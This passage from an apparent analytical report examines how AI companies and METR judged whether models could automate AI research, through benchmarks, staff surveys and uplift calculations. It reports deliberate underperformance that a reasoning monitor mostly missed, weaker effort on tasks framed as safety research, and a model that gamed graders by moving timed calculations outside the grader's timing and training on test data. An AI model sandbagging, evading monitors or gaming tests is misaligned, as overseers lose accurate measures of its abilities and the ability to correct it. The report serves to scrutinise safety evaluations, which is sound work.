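This check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. A developer could undermine the check by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless, or by changing the model's design so that it does more of its thinking without writing it down. METR asked OpenAI about such possibilities in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that neither the scores nor the reasoning was misleading. METR's conclusion therefore depended partly on OpenAI's honesty and on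 how well OpenAI understood its own training.

METR used the GPT-5 result again in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement because the horizon was on trend and OpenAI had made no changes relevant to these risks in the model's architecture, training incentives or access. Extending a safety argument this way is efficient, but each extension leaves less margin. The upper end of the interval was about a seventh of 40 hours. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

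### OpenAI's verdicts, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI assessed its own model, GPT-5, and found it below the "High" threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold when it is as useful to every researcher as a mid-career engineer would be. One test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, used 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 scored about 2%, which looked like strong evidence that it could not solve such problems.

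OpenAI later dropped that test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model's release, explains that a review found some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. Another old test, in which models make requested changes to OpenAI's code, was becoming too easy, with models getting close to the maximum score. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, it introduced a new set of five tests, which it also used for GPT-6 Astra.

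| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast programs for OpenAI's own chips | Speed compared with a baseline, if the output is correct |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on one chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
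| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model at a given skill within five hours, on one chip | Share of the gap closed between the raw model and its makers' finished version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among strong reference solutions |

These scales have different limits. On NanoGPT, the best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A score of 100% would require training in no time, so a model much better than people could still outscore them. PostTrainBench Lite caps scores at 1. If the raw model scores 20 on some skill and its makers' version scores 60, an agent that raises the raw model's score to 50 gets 0.75, and one that raises it to 60 or 90 gets 1.

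OpenAI put particular weight on debugging. Bugs waste computing power and delay results, and finding them often means searching through a lot of information without building anything new. OpenAI therefore expected debugging to be one of the first research skills to improve. That makes it a sensible proxy task, since a model that can't find the fault in an experiment is unlikely to run a research programme. In six of the tasks, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour by other models, or flawed training environments, without being told what to look for.

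GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but still below its "indicative threshold" for High. It also found that Astra did well at writing kernels and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT, but noted that training a small model does not show that Astra can design and operate a very large training run. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach High, and later in September concluded the same about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

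Astra's debugging score is much weaker evidence of inability than GPT-5's 2% appeared to be. The test has only 41 bugs. If they are a random sample of the bugs that OpenAI's researchers meet, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 88%. The test also measures what Astra does alone, whereas High is defined by how much the model helps researchers. An assistant that finds most of the bugs that take experienced colleagues hours or days would be very useful to them, even if it never found the rest.

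The negative verdicts ended 75 days later, on November 17, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, though not the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI used the same five tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi singled out a huge jump on NanoGPT as an example of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful at a task. He did not think the tests alone gave a great picture, but considered them good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model.

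OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had released externally that met the High threshold. An unreleased model could have met it earlier, which matters because a company's researchers benefit from its internal models too. OpenAI could no longer argue that GPT-6.2 Astra was too limited to pose a risk, so it described how such a model might do harm in research, for example by altering an evaluation's results or misleading researchers about an experiment.

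### RE-Bench at Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind and Amazon both relied largely on RE-Bench to conclude that their models had not reached the threshold, but their results were very different.

In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind said that the best runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. It still judged the model to be below its alert threshold, a warning level set below the real threshold. It said it had set the alert higher because people had often written their solutions under tighter time limits than an expert would normally face. This is a good reason not to treat a score of 100% as equal to an expert's work, but it doesn't establish how much higher the alert should be.

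Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, both above the human reference solutions. Google DeepMind still judged both models to be below the alert threshold, and therefore below the thresholds for accelerating and automating research.

A low score would support that conclusion, but a score above the human reference can't support it in the same way. Google DeepMind may well have been right, since RE-Bench leaves out most of what researchers do, but showing that requires evidence other than the RE-Bench score.

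Amazon could more easily argue that its model was unable to automate AI research. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues tested the company's most capable model on the RE-Bench problems and described its attempts at three of them.

In one, Nova Premier had to repair a language model whose table of word representations was damaged. It correctly located the fault and worked out the model's hidden dimensions from a series of error messages, but the repaired model crashed during scoring, so it got no valid score. In another, it had to speed up a training script. It found several of the right settings to change but had trouble combining them. In the third, it had to build a word-predicting model from a short list of permitted operations. After several crashes, it produced a model that ran, but the loss of about 7.84 was no better than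 the starting point.

Krishna and colleagues don't report an overall score. They gave METR the full transcripts for six of the problems, and METR rescored the submissions by hand after removing errors caused by the scaffolding. Each solution either did not work or was materially worse than the reference. METR thought that more runs would almost certainly strengthen this finding, and that better prompts or modest fine-tuning would probably not change it. METR agreed with Amazon that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold, which requires a model to replace human researchers entirely, and advised Amazon to test again as the model changed.

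This is close to the ideal case for an inability claim, because the threshold was very high, the model failed at tasks far below it, and outsiders read what the model had done. The same results are much weaker evidence about whether the model could speed up Amazon's researchers.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked on research problems together or against each other, while other models judged how safely they behaved. The judges flagged 32.2% of the copies of Nova Premier, compared with 17.4% for its predecessor, Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold. It said the rate rose because the newer model is capable of more complex interactions. The simulations are poor evidence for or against research ability, because the judges scored conduct, such as unsafe use of tools or getting around safeguards, rather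 than the quality of the research.

### What score would have changed the verdict

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He mainly complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported results that often looked strong and then declared their models safe, usually without explaining why the results implied safety or what results would have changed their minds. He also thought the companies were failing to draw out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to tell how badly. He was most concerned about biology and cybersecurity, but the criticism also applies to research automation.

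OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's score of 78.05% on the debugging test was below the indicative threshold, but did not say what the threshold was. If it was 80%, Astra would have reached it by solving one more bug, and OpenAI should have expected the next model to cross it or suspected that Astra already had. If it was 95%, Astra would have needed to solve seven more, and OpenAI had some time before a model was likely to cross it. Readers who knew the threshold in September would have had a better idea of what verdict to expect on GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

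OpenAI does publish such numbers for biology, so readers can see and dispute how it set its thresholds. For one test of whether models can correct laboratory procedures, it had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the same questions and set the threshold at 54%, the 80th percentile of their scores. Astra scored below that but exceeded the thresholds on three other tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. For harder tests with no obvious human comparison, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and admitted that setting a threshold was difficult.

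There are reasonable arguments for a vaguer rule. Judging whether a model can replace a research engineer requires several tests as well as employees' experience of using it, and no single score should decide it. Tests also become outdated quickly. If Google DeepMind had promised in 2024 to act once a model's average score on RE-Bench matched the human reference solutions, it would have had to act by November 2025, based on a few small problems. And a published threshold gives a company a target to stay just below.

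These are better arguments against an automatic trigger than against disclosure. METR published two numbers for GPT-5 and said only that it would be much less confident if the model reached either, which left it free to weigh other evidence. A company could do the same and name its number before running the test. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a company raised its threshold because it learned that the test was too easy or because its model had passed. Google DeepMind gave a reason for setting its alert above the best human solutions, but readers of its Gemini reports could not tell how far above, or how close the score of 1.27 had come to the alert level.

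### When a low score shows inability

Even a clear threshold is useful only if the test score reflects what the model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that other prompts, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding could elicit more capability from Astra than its own tests did.

Measurement errors matter more when a model is close to the threshold. Most of Nova Premier's submissions didn't work, so even with modestly better elicitation it would have been far from automating research. METR estimated that one source of error, faulty tests, changed GPT-5's time horizon by less than a fifth, while the horizon would have had to be 17.5 times as long to reach the threshold. OpenAI gave no comparable estimate for Astra's debugging score, where finding a few more bugs might have mattered.

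Computing power is a less visible limit. In its cybersecurity assessment, OpenAI let Astra work on a widely used web browser and delegate parts of the job to up to 64 copies of itself, called subagents. Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had stopped the test after a day. Experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

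The research tests set tighter limits. PostTrainBench Lite allows five hours on one chip, half the time of the full version. MLE-Bench Revised compares a model's ordinary solutions with reference solutions that OpenAI produced using extra computing power, so a low rank may partly reflect that extra power. Such limits make tests affordable and their results comparable across models. But OpenAI's researchers don't have to work within them, and a company that can run thousands of agents for weeks has a lot to gain from a model that succeeds only with a large computing budget. A developer could address this by testing at several budgets. If the score stops rising well short of the threshold, more computing power probably won't help. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't shown the most the model can do.

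The remaining possibility is that the model could do the task but doesn't. Open refusals are fairly easy to handle. On a 60-question biology test, Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a success, which raised the score to 90%, above the 80% threshold. For its most advanced biology tests, OpenAI also used a helpful-only version, which scored about the same as the normal one, so refusals don't explain why both stayed below the thresholds.

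Filters around a model can have the same effect as refusals. When Amazon tested Nova Premier on hacking puzzles, its content filters stopped the model before it finished at least one attack, and Krishna and colleagues attributed several other incomplete attempts to safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. These failures show that the safeguards worked in those tests, but the model may still be able to complete the attacks without them. METR saw no sign in the RE-Bench transcripts that refusals were hiding any ability. However, filters had been active in the research simulations, so METR recommended that Amazon repeat some of those simulations with the safeguards off.

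Hidden underperformance is much harder to rule out. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time under the same instruction. On coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. The first layer of the system OpenAI uses in practice, which also sees the model's actions, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

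This weakens the kind of check METR relied on for GPT-5 a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found two reasons for concern. Astra could follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, up from less than four minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

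All of OpenAI's sandbagging results come from telling the model to underperform. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra did not hide what it was doing on the knowledge test. When Astra had to solve difficult maths problems in secret while doing other work, a monitor with access to everything always detected it. But deliberately failing a test takes far less planning, because a model that knows the right answer to a multiple-choice question only has to pick another one.

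Some evidence suggests that a model's effort can depend on the purpose of the work, even when no one asks it to hold back. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on a set of coding tasks when they were framed as safety research, but about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. A developer that saw only the lower figure would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third.

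This doesn't show that Astra held back on OpenAI's self-improvement tests. Those tests look like ordinary capabilities work, and Astra did better when tasks were framed that way. But developers can no longer assume that a model that accepts a task is trying its best. They could check by giving the model the same problems under several descriptions and comparing the scores, which takes little effort and doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning.

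Zvi suspects that something similar affected the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI's tests found very little progress in biology, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Zvi's best explanation is that the model noticed the tests and was less inclined to do well, whether or not it made a conscious choice. The evaluators may instead have measured different skills. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and that is a bad sign for claims that models lack an ability.

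If a model that underperforms on tests also holds back when employees give it real work, the company gets less help from it, and a claim that it isn't speeding up research may be true for now. But a claim that it can't speed up research would be false, and the company would have no safeguards ready if the model, or a slightly retrained version, began using its full abilities.

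## May 2025–May 2026: Anthropic moves from benchmarks to staff surveys

Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic found that its models kept passing the tests it had used to show that they could not do AI research, so it turned to its own researchers for an answer. In May 2025 it could still list tasks that Claude Opus 4 failed. By February 2026 its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees.

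### The research tasks

Anthropic had to decide whether each model had reached AI R&D-4, its threshold for replacing a junior researcher. For Opus 4, Anthropic used two sets of tasks. The first contained engineering problems, such as speeding up a kernel, training a simulated four-legged robot to move, and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. The second contained smaller versions of projects its own researchers had worked on. Anthropic combined the scores on the second set into a weighted average and set the cut-off at 0.6, low enough to be confident that a model scoring below it could not replace a junior researcher. A score above 0.6 meant only that Anthropic had to look more closely.

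Opus 4 scored 0.355 on the second set, below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's 0.440. Anthropic suspected that it had tuned the instructions too closely to the older model. That would be a failure of elicitation, but Opus 4's score was so far below 0.6 that fixing the instructions was unlikely to change the verdict.

Anthropic also had four employees each spend more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research. None of them thought it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic had decided in advance to rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3 times. Four people is a small sample, but in May 2025 their answers only had to confirm what the tasks already suggested.

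The table gives the results for Opus 4 and three later models.

| Task | Cut-off | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 100× | 73× | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 3× | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (error, lower is better) | 5.3 | 6.15 | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
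| Train a simulated robot (multiple of cut-off) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% | 9% | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Second set of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Most of the evidence that Anthropic's models could not automate AI research disappeared between May and November 2025. Opus 4.5 passed most of the cut-offs, though on the second set it scored 0.604 against a cut-off of 0.6. Anthropic noted how narrow this margin was, but a score below 0.6 was supposed to make it confident that a model lacked the ability, and no model it tested afterwards scored that low.

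Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 difficult software repairs in one of Anthropic's older tests, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average. Both scores were still just under the cut-off of half, which was the result Anthropic wanted. The test was part of an easier checkpoint that Anthropic had once used to rule out the research thresholds. Anthropic no longer relied on that checkpoint and tested for the full threshold instead.

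The kernel results show how much an assessment of a model's capabilities can depend on elicitation. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, just below the eight-hour mark, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, above the 40-hour mark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 takes this as a sign that the tools, rather than the model itself, were limiting some of its abilities.

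Scores could also be too high. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model moved its calculations in one task outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In another task, it trained its forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic discarded those runs and had people check the best remaining ones.

### Asking heavy users, then ordinary ones

Anthropic ruled out AI R&D-4 after Opus 4.5 had passed the tests. It explained that the tasks resembled parts of a junior researcher's day, while the job requires working coherently for weeks and collaborating with other people. This reasonably describes what the tasks left out, but Anthropic had no test of the missing abilities, so it asked employees whether the model had them.

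The 18 participants in the Opus 4.5 survey came mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity, a 100% gain, and the mean estimate was a 220% gain. Two described the model, with significant caveats, as nearly a complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold.

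Anthropic also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It intended these reports to serve as the affirmative case on misalignment that AI R&D-4 required, whether or not a model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible because it made less depend on the increasingly doubtful claim that its models could not automate AI research. Anthropic still kept making that claim, and in February 2026 used it to argue that the risk from automated research was low.

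In a survey about Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic). Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as also saying that the model could not handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

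The participants' estimates of their own uplift ranged from 30% (1.3 times as much work done) to 700% (8 times as much), with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. In a group this small, one large answer can raise the mean considerably. If all 16 participants answered and only one said 700%, the mean of the other 15 was about 115%.

The mean was lower than for Opus 4.5, but this doesn't suggest that the new model was less useful, because the sample had changed. Instead of choosing mainly heavy users, Anthropic had deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic acknowledged that each approach has a drawback. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model don't know what it can do. Changing the sample between models also makes it impossible to tell how much of any change in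 the answers came from the model.

This time Anthropic set no rule in advance for interpreting the survey. The verdict would have been the same under the 2025 rule, since fewer than half of participants said yes even at first, and their median estimate was 2x rather than 3x.

The written comments were more informative than the numbers. Participants said the model lacked "taste" in choosing simple solutions, missed the consequences of changes that no test covered, and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. But several thought it had enough raw ability for L4 work, and said that with some guidance it sometimes finished in less than a day a task that would take an L4 a week. Such a model can't replace a junior researcher, but it can reduce how many of them a senior researcher needs. Anthropic's review of how employees used Claude Code supported the criticisms, finding many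 real tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

Anthropic called ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it highly probable that models would cross it soon. It also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But a model with such goals could use the same access to make itself look less capable.

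In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 safeguards. But he thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably produce the right answer for a future Opus 5.

### METR's objections to the survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models. Anthropic argued that these models could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research would probably be among the first fields in which automation became dangerous. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concludes that the staff survey provides little evidence about the level of risk.

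METR's most straightforward objection is to the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers both a 45% chance and a 0.1% chance. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 30%, Anthropic would still have obtained its 0 out of 16, and a 30% chance is far too high to call the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

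METR also doubted that employees can judge these things accurately. It cited its 2025 developer trial, in which programmers thought AI had made them faster although it had slowed them down. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could predict how much it would improve with better tools.

METR considered the sample size a lesser problem. Even if Anthropic had chosen 16 employees at random and none had said yes, up to about 17% of its technical staff might still have disagreed with them, at the usual 95% confidence level. With the five original dissenters, the plausible range is roughly 11% to 59%. A larger survey would narrow these ranges, but it would not correct an error that most employees share.

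The survey's wording may also have influenced participants. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and participants read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out. A heading above the most important question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead employees to understate what the model could do, and recommended more neutral wording.

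Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR, which received only summaries of the conversations, saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured them. But selective checking creates a bias even if every conversation is fair. Suppose two of the five had thought the threshold was easier to meet than it was, and two of the other eleven had thought it was harder. Anthropic would discover the first two mistakes but not the other two, so the count could only fall.

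One of the five never said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. Accurately reported, 15 people thought the threshold unlikely and one did not directly answer. The difference is small, but "none of 16" suggests unanimity. METR treated the discrepancy as a significant issue in its original review, but also published an updated version that omits it because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

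METR's other two significant objections would apply even if the survey were perfect. One was that Anthropic had not argued for its assumption that AI research would become dangerous before other fields such as biology. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and experts in each field.

The more important gap was that Anthropic considered only full automation. METR asked readers to imagine AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people choose the overall direction. Every employee could truthfully say that such a system can't replace an L4, because it can't decide what to work on, even if it made the company's progress several times as fast. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation, but marked itself "uncertain" on whether this was enough to consider the risk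 low.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion anyway

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the risk report alone. By May it also had its own measurements of the model, including its time horizon and early results on MirrorCode's long programming tasks. The public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research, and Anthropic had privately shared analyses of employees' use of the model and examples of its mistakes.

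This is consistent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. An example with invented numbers shows how months of public use could provide most of the reassurance. Suppose METR had started with a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 was dangerously good at research. If the survey result was 90% likely for a harmless model and 60% likely for a dangerous one, it lowers the chance to about 7%. If months of public use without an alarming report were 95% likely for a harmless model and 10% likely for a dangerous one, they lower it further, to about 0.8%.

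That evidence arrived late, however. Anthropic's employees could use an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. METR's official review of the report on Opus 4.6 started ten days later, and METR explicitly said that its conclusion did not cover the newer model. By the time METR published the review in May, Opus 4.6 had not been Anthropic's most capable model for more than two months. Mythos Preview was also available to only a few outsiders, so there could be no months of public experience to provide reassurance about it. When a company uses a new model internally, it has to rely on the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

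METR recommended that Anthropic also track measures that might give earlier warning, such as improvements in the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on different parts of AI research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the whole review, but it did not use the veto or redact anything. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future.

### The verdict on Mythos Preview

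By April 2026 Anthropic no longer used the research tasks as evidence. Of the 18 employees it surveyed about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. This time Anthropic did not talk to the participants, though it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers.

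Anthropic based its verdict mainly on the daily experience of its staff. The officer in charge of the safety policy talked to employees, watched their work, and judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, particularly senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

Anthropic did publish some examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It noted a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an unusually fast 7.473 as a new best. In another, it gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software worked before the user asked it to run the simple test that settled the question. Anthropic had assigned several people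 to such problems for months and did not expect better elicitation to solve them. These failures are good evidence that the model needed supervision, but much weaker evidence about how fast research can go with a supervised model.

In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Finding and implementing these insights would probably have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week. The model was poor at judging its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions, but it had little time for experiments and might have done better with more.

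Anthropic also introduced a measurement that did not depend on anyone's impressions. It used the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Anthropic divided the recent rate of improvement in its best models' AECI scores by the earlier rate, so a ratio of 2 would mean the rate had doubled. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose as the turning point. Few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its score was very uncertain.

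Under a policy Anthropic had adopted in February, the threshold was now AI roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. A steady trend would have ruled that out, but the trend had bent upwards, so Anthropic had to argue that AI was not the cause. It gave four reasons.

Anthropic traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that they had received little help from AI. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish. It also argued that any acceleration in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the trend was not evidence of what the new model would contribute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up progress, a stronger one should do so even more.

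Anthropic's third reason was that several early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview proved less significant when the company investigated them. In some cases, the model had carefully carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only the positive claims, so this check, like the follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey, could only lower the estimate.

Its remaining reason was that people can become much more productive without progress speeding up by the same factor. Greenblatt challenged this argument in the most detail. The argument also mattered for more than one model, since on May 28 Anthropic (2026) judged that its new Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low.

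Outside estimates of the model's ability were even less certain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's benchmark scores into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. METR considered its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

### What "four times as productive" means

Anthropic asked technical employees how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4 times. A geometric mean is less sensitive to a few very large answers than an ordinary mean is. For answers of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary mean is 5. Unless the median was much lower, Mythos Preview would have failed the second part of the 2025 rule, which required a median boost below 3 times.

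Anthropic said it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. But it estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that reaching twice the speed would require an uplift roughly ten times as large.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the 4 means. He distinguishes several possibilities:

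- **Faster employees.** The company would be equally happy if everyone worked 4 times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had no AI.
- **More employees.** The company would be equally happy with 4 times as many similar people and no AI. This is worth much less, because many research steps have to happen one after another.
- **The same work without AI.** Last week's work would have taken 4 times as long by hand.

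The speedup on tasks people did with AI can be much larger than the increase in the value of their work. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make eight charts in an hour, and each would have taken an hour by hand. She made those charts 8 times as fast. But without AI she would have made only the two charts that mattered, in two hours, so the real gain is closer to 2 times. METR (2026) tried to separate the two measures by asking about both speed and value in a survey that was larger and more detailed than Anthropic's.

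Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview was worth about as much as having employees work 1.55 times as fast. If he came to believe the true factor was 4, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. He wanted Anthropic to publish the survey's exact question and say how long people had spent answering it. He would also rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions than from a representative sample.

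### From uplift to progress

The calculation has two steps. The first is to work out how much faster all of the research labour becomes when AI speeds up only part of it. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, then:

speed of labour = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If AI makes half of the work 4 times as fast, work that used to take 100 hours takes 62.5 (50 for the unaffected half and 12.5 for the other), so labour is 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, labour would be only twice as fast. Greenblatt's 1.55 would result if AI made 47% of the work 4 times as fast, so his guess and the survey could both be right if employees were thinking mainly of the tasks that AI helps with.

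The second step allows for computing power. Greenblatt uses a formula that economists often apply to production:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^α × computing power^(1 − α)

Both inputs are expressed as multiples of their previous level. The exponent α measures how much progress depends on labour rather than on chips for experiments. If α were 1, chips would not matter, and if it were 0, additional labour would be useless. With fixed computing power and an α of 0.5, making labour 1.6 times as fast makes algorithmic progress about 1.26 (√1.6) times as fast.

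The result changes a great deal with both assumptions. The table keeps the fourfold speed-up and the supply of chips fixed.

| Share of work that AI makes 4 times as fast | Speed of labour | Algorithmic progress, α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| 100% | 4 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.64 |

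Anthropic's threshold concerned total AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about a third of that progress to training models on more chips and two thirds to better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. Only the bottom right corner of the table reaches that level. With half of the work sped up and an α of 0.5, total progress would be about 1.18 times as fast, far below the threshold.

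Greenblatt's preferred α is 0.55, although he finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. If employees really were 4 times as fast at everything, his formula would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and total progress about 1.75 times as fast. This is not far below Anthropic's threshold, and with an α of 0.7, total progress would exceed the threshold at 2.1 times as fast. With an α of 0.55, employees would need to be about 5.3 times as fast to double total progress.

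Anthropic's estimate was very different. It said the uplift would have to be about ten times as large as it was, which means an uplift of around 40 times. In Greenblatt's formula, employees working 40 times as fast would make total progress more than 5 times as fast. For total progress only to double, α would have to be about 0.25, below the range he considers plausible. Anthropic might have had good reasons to think that chips limit its research that severely, but it did not say what value of α it had used. Its estimate also makes sense if the survey's figure of 4 overstates how much faster employees work, as Greenblatt suspects, but then that figure is a poor measure of how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

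## February–August 2026: A new threshold and a weaker claim

Anthropic replaced its safety policy on February 24, 2026, the day its employees got access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It dropped the threshold for a model that could replace a junior researcher, which it had been struggling to show its models hadn't reached using staff surveys. It kept only the higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and changed what it would have to do if a model crossed it. Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July, and two of those revisions reworded the threshold again.

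### The end of the promise to pause

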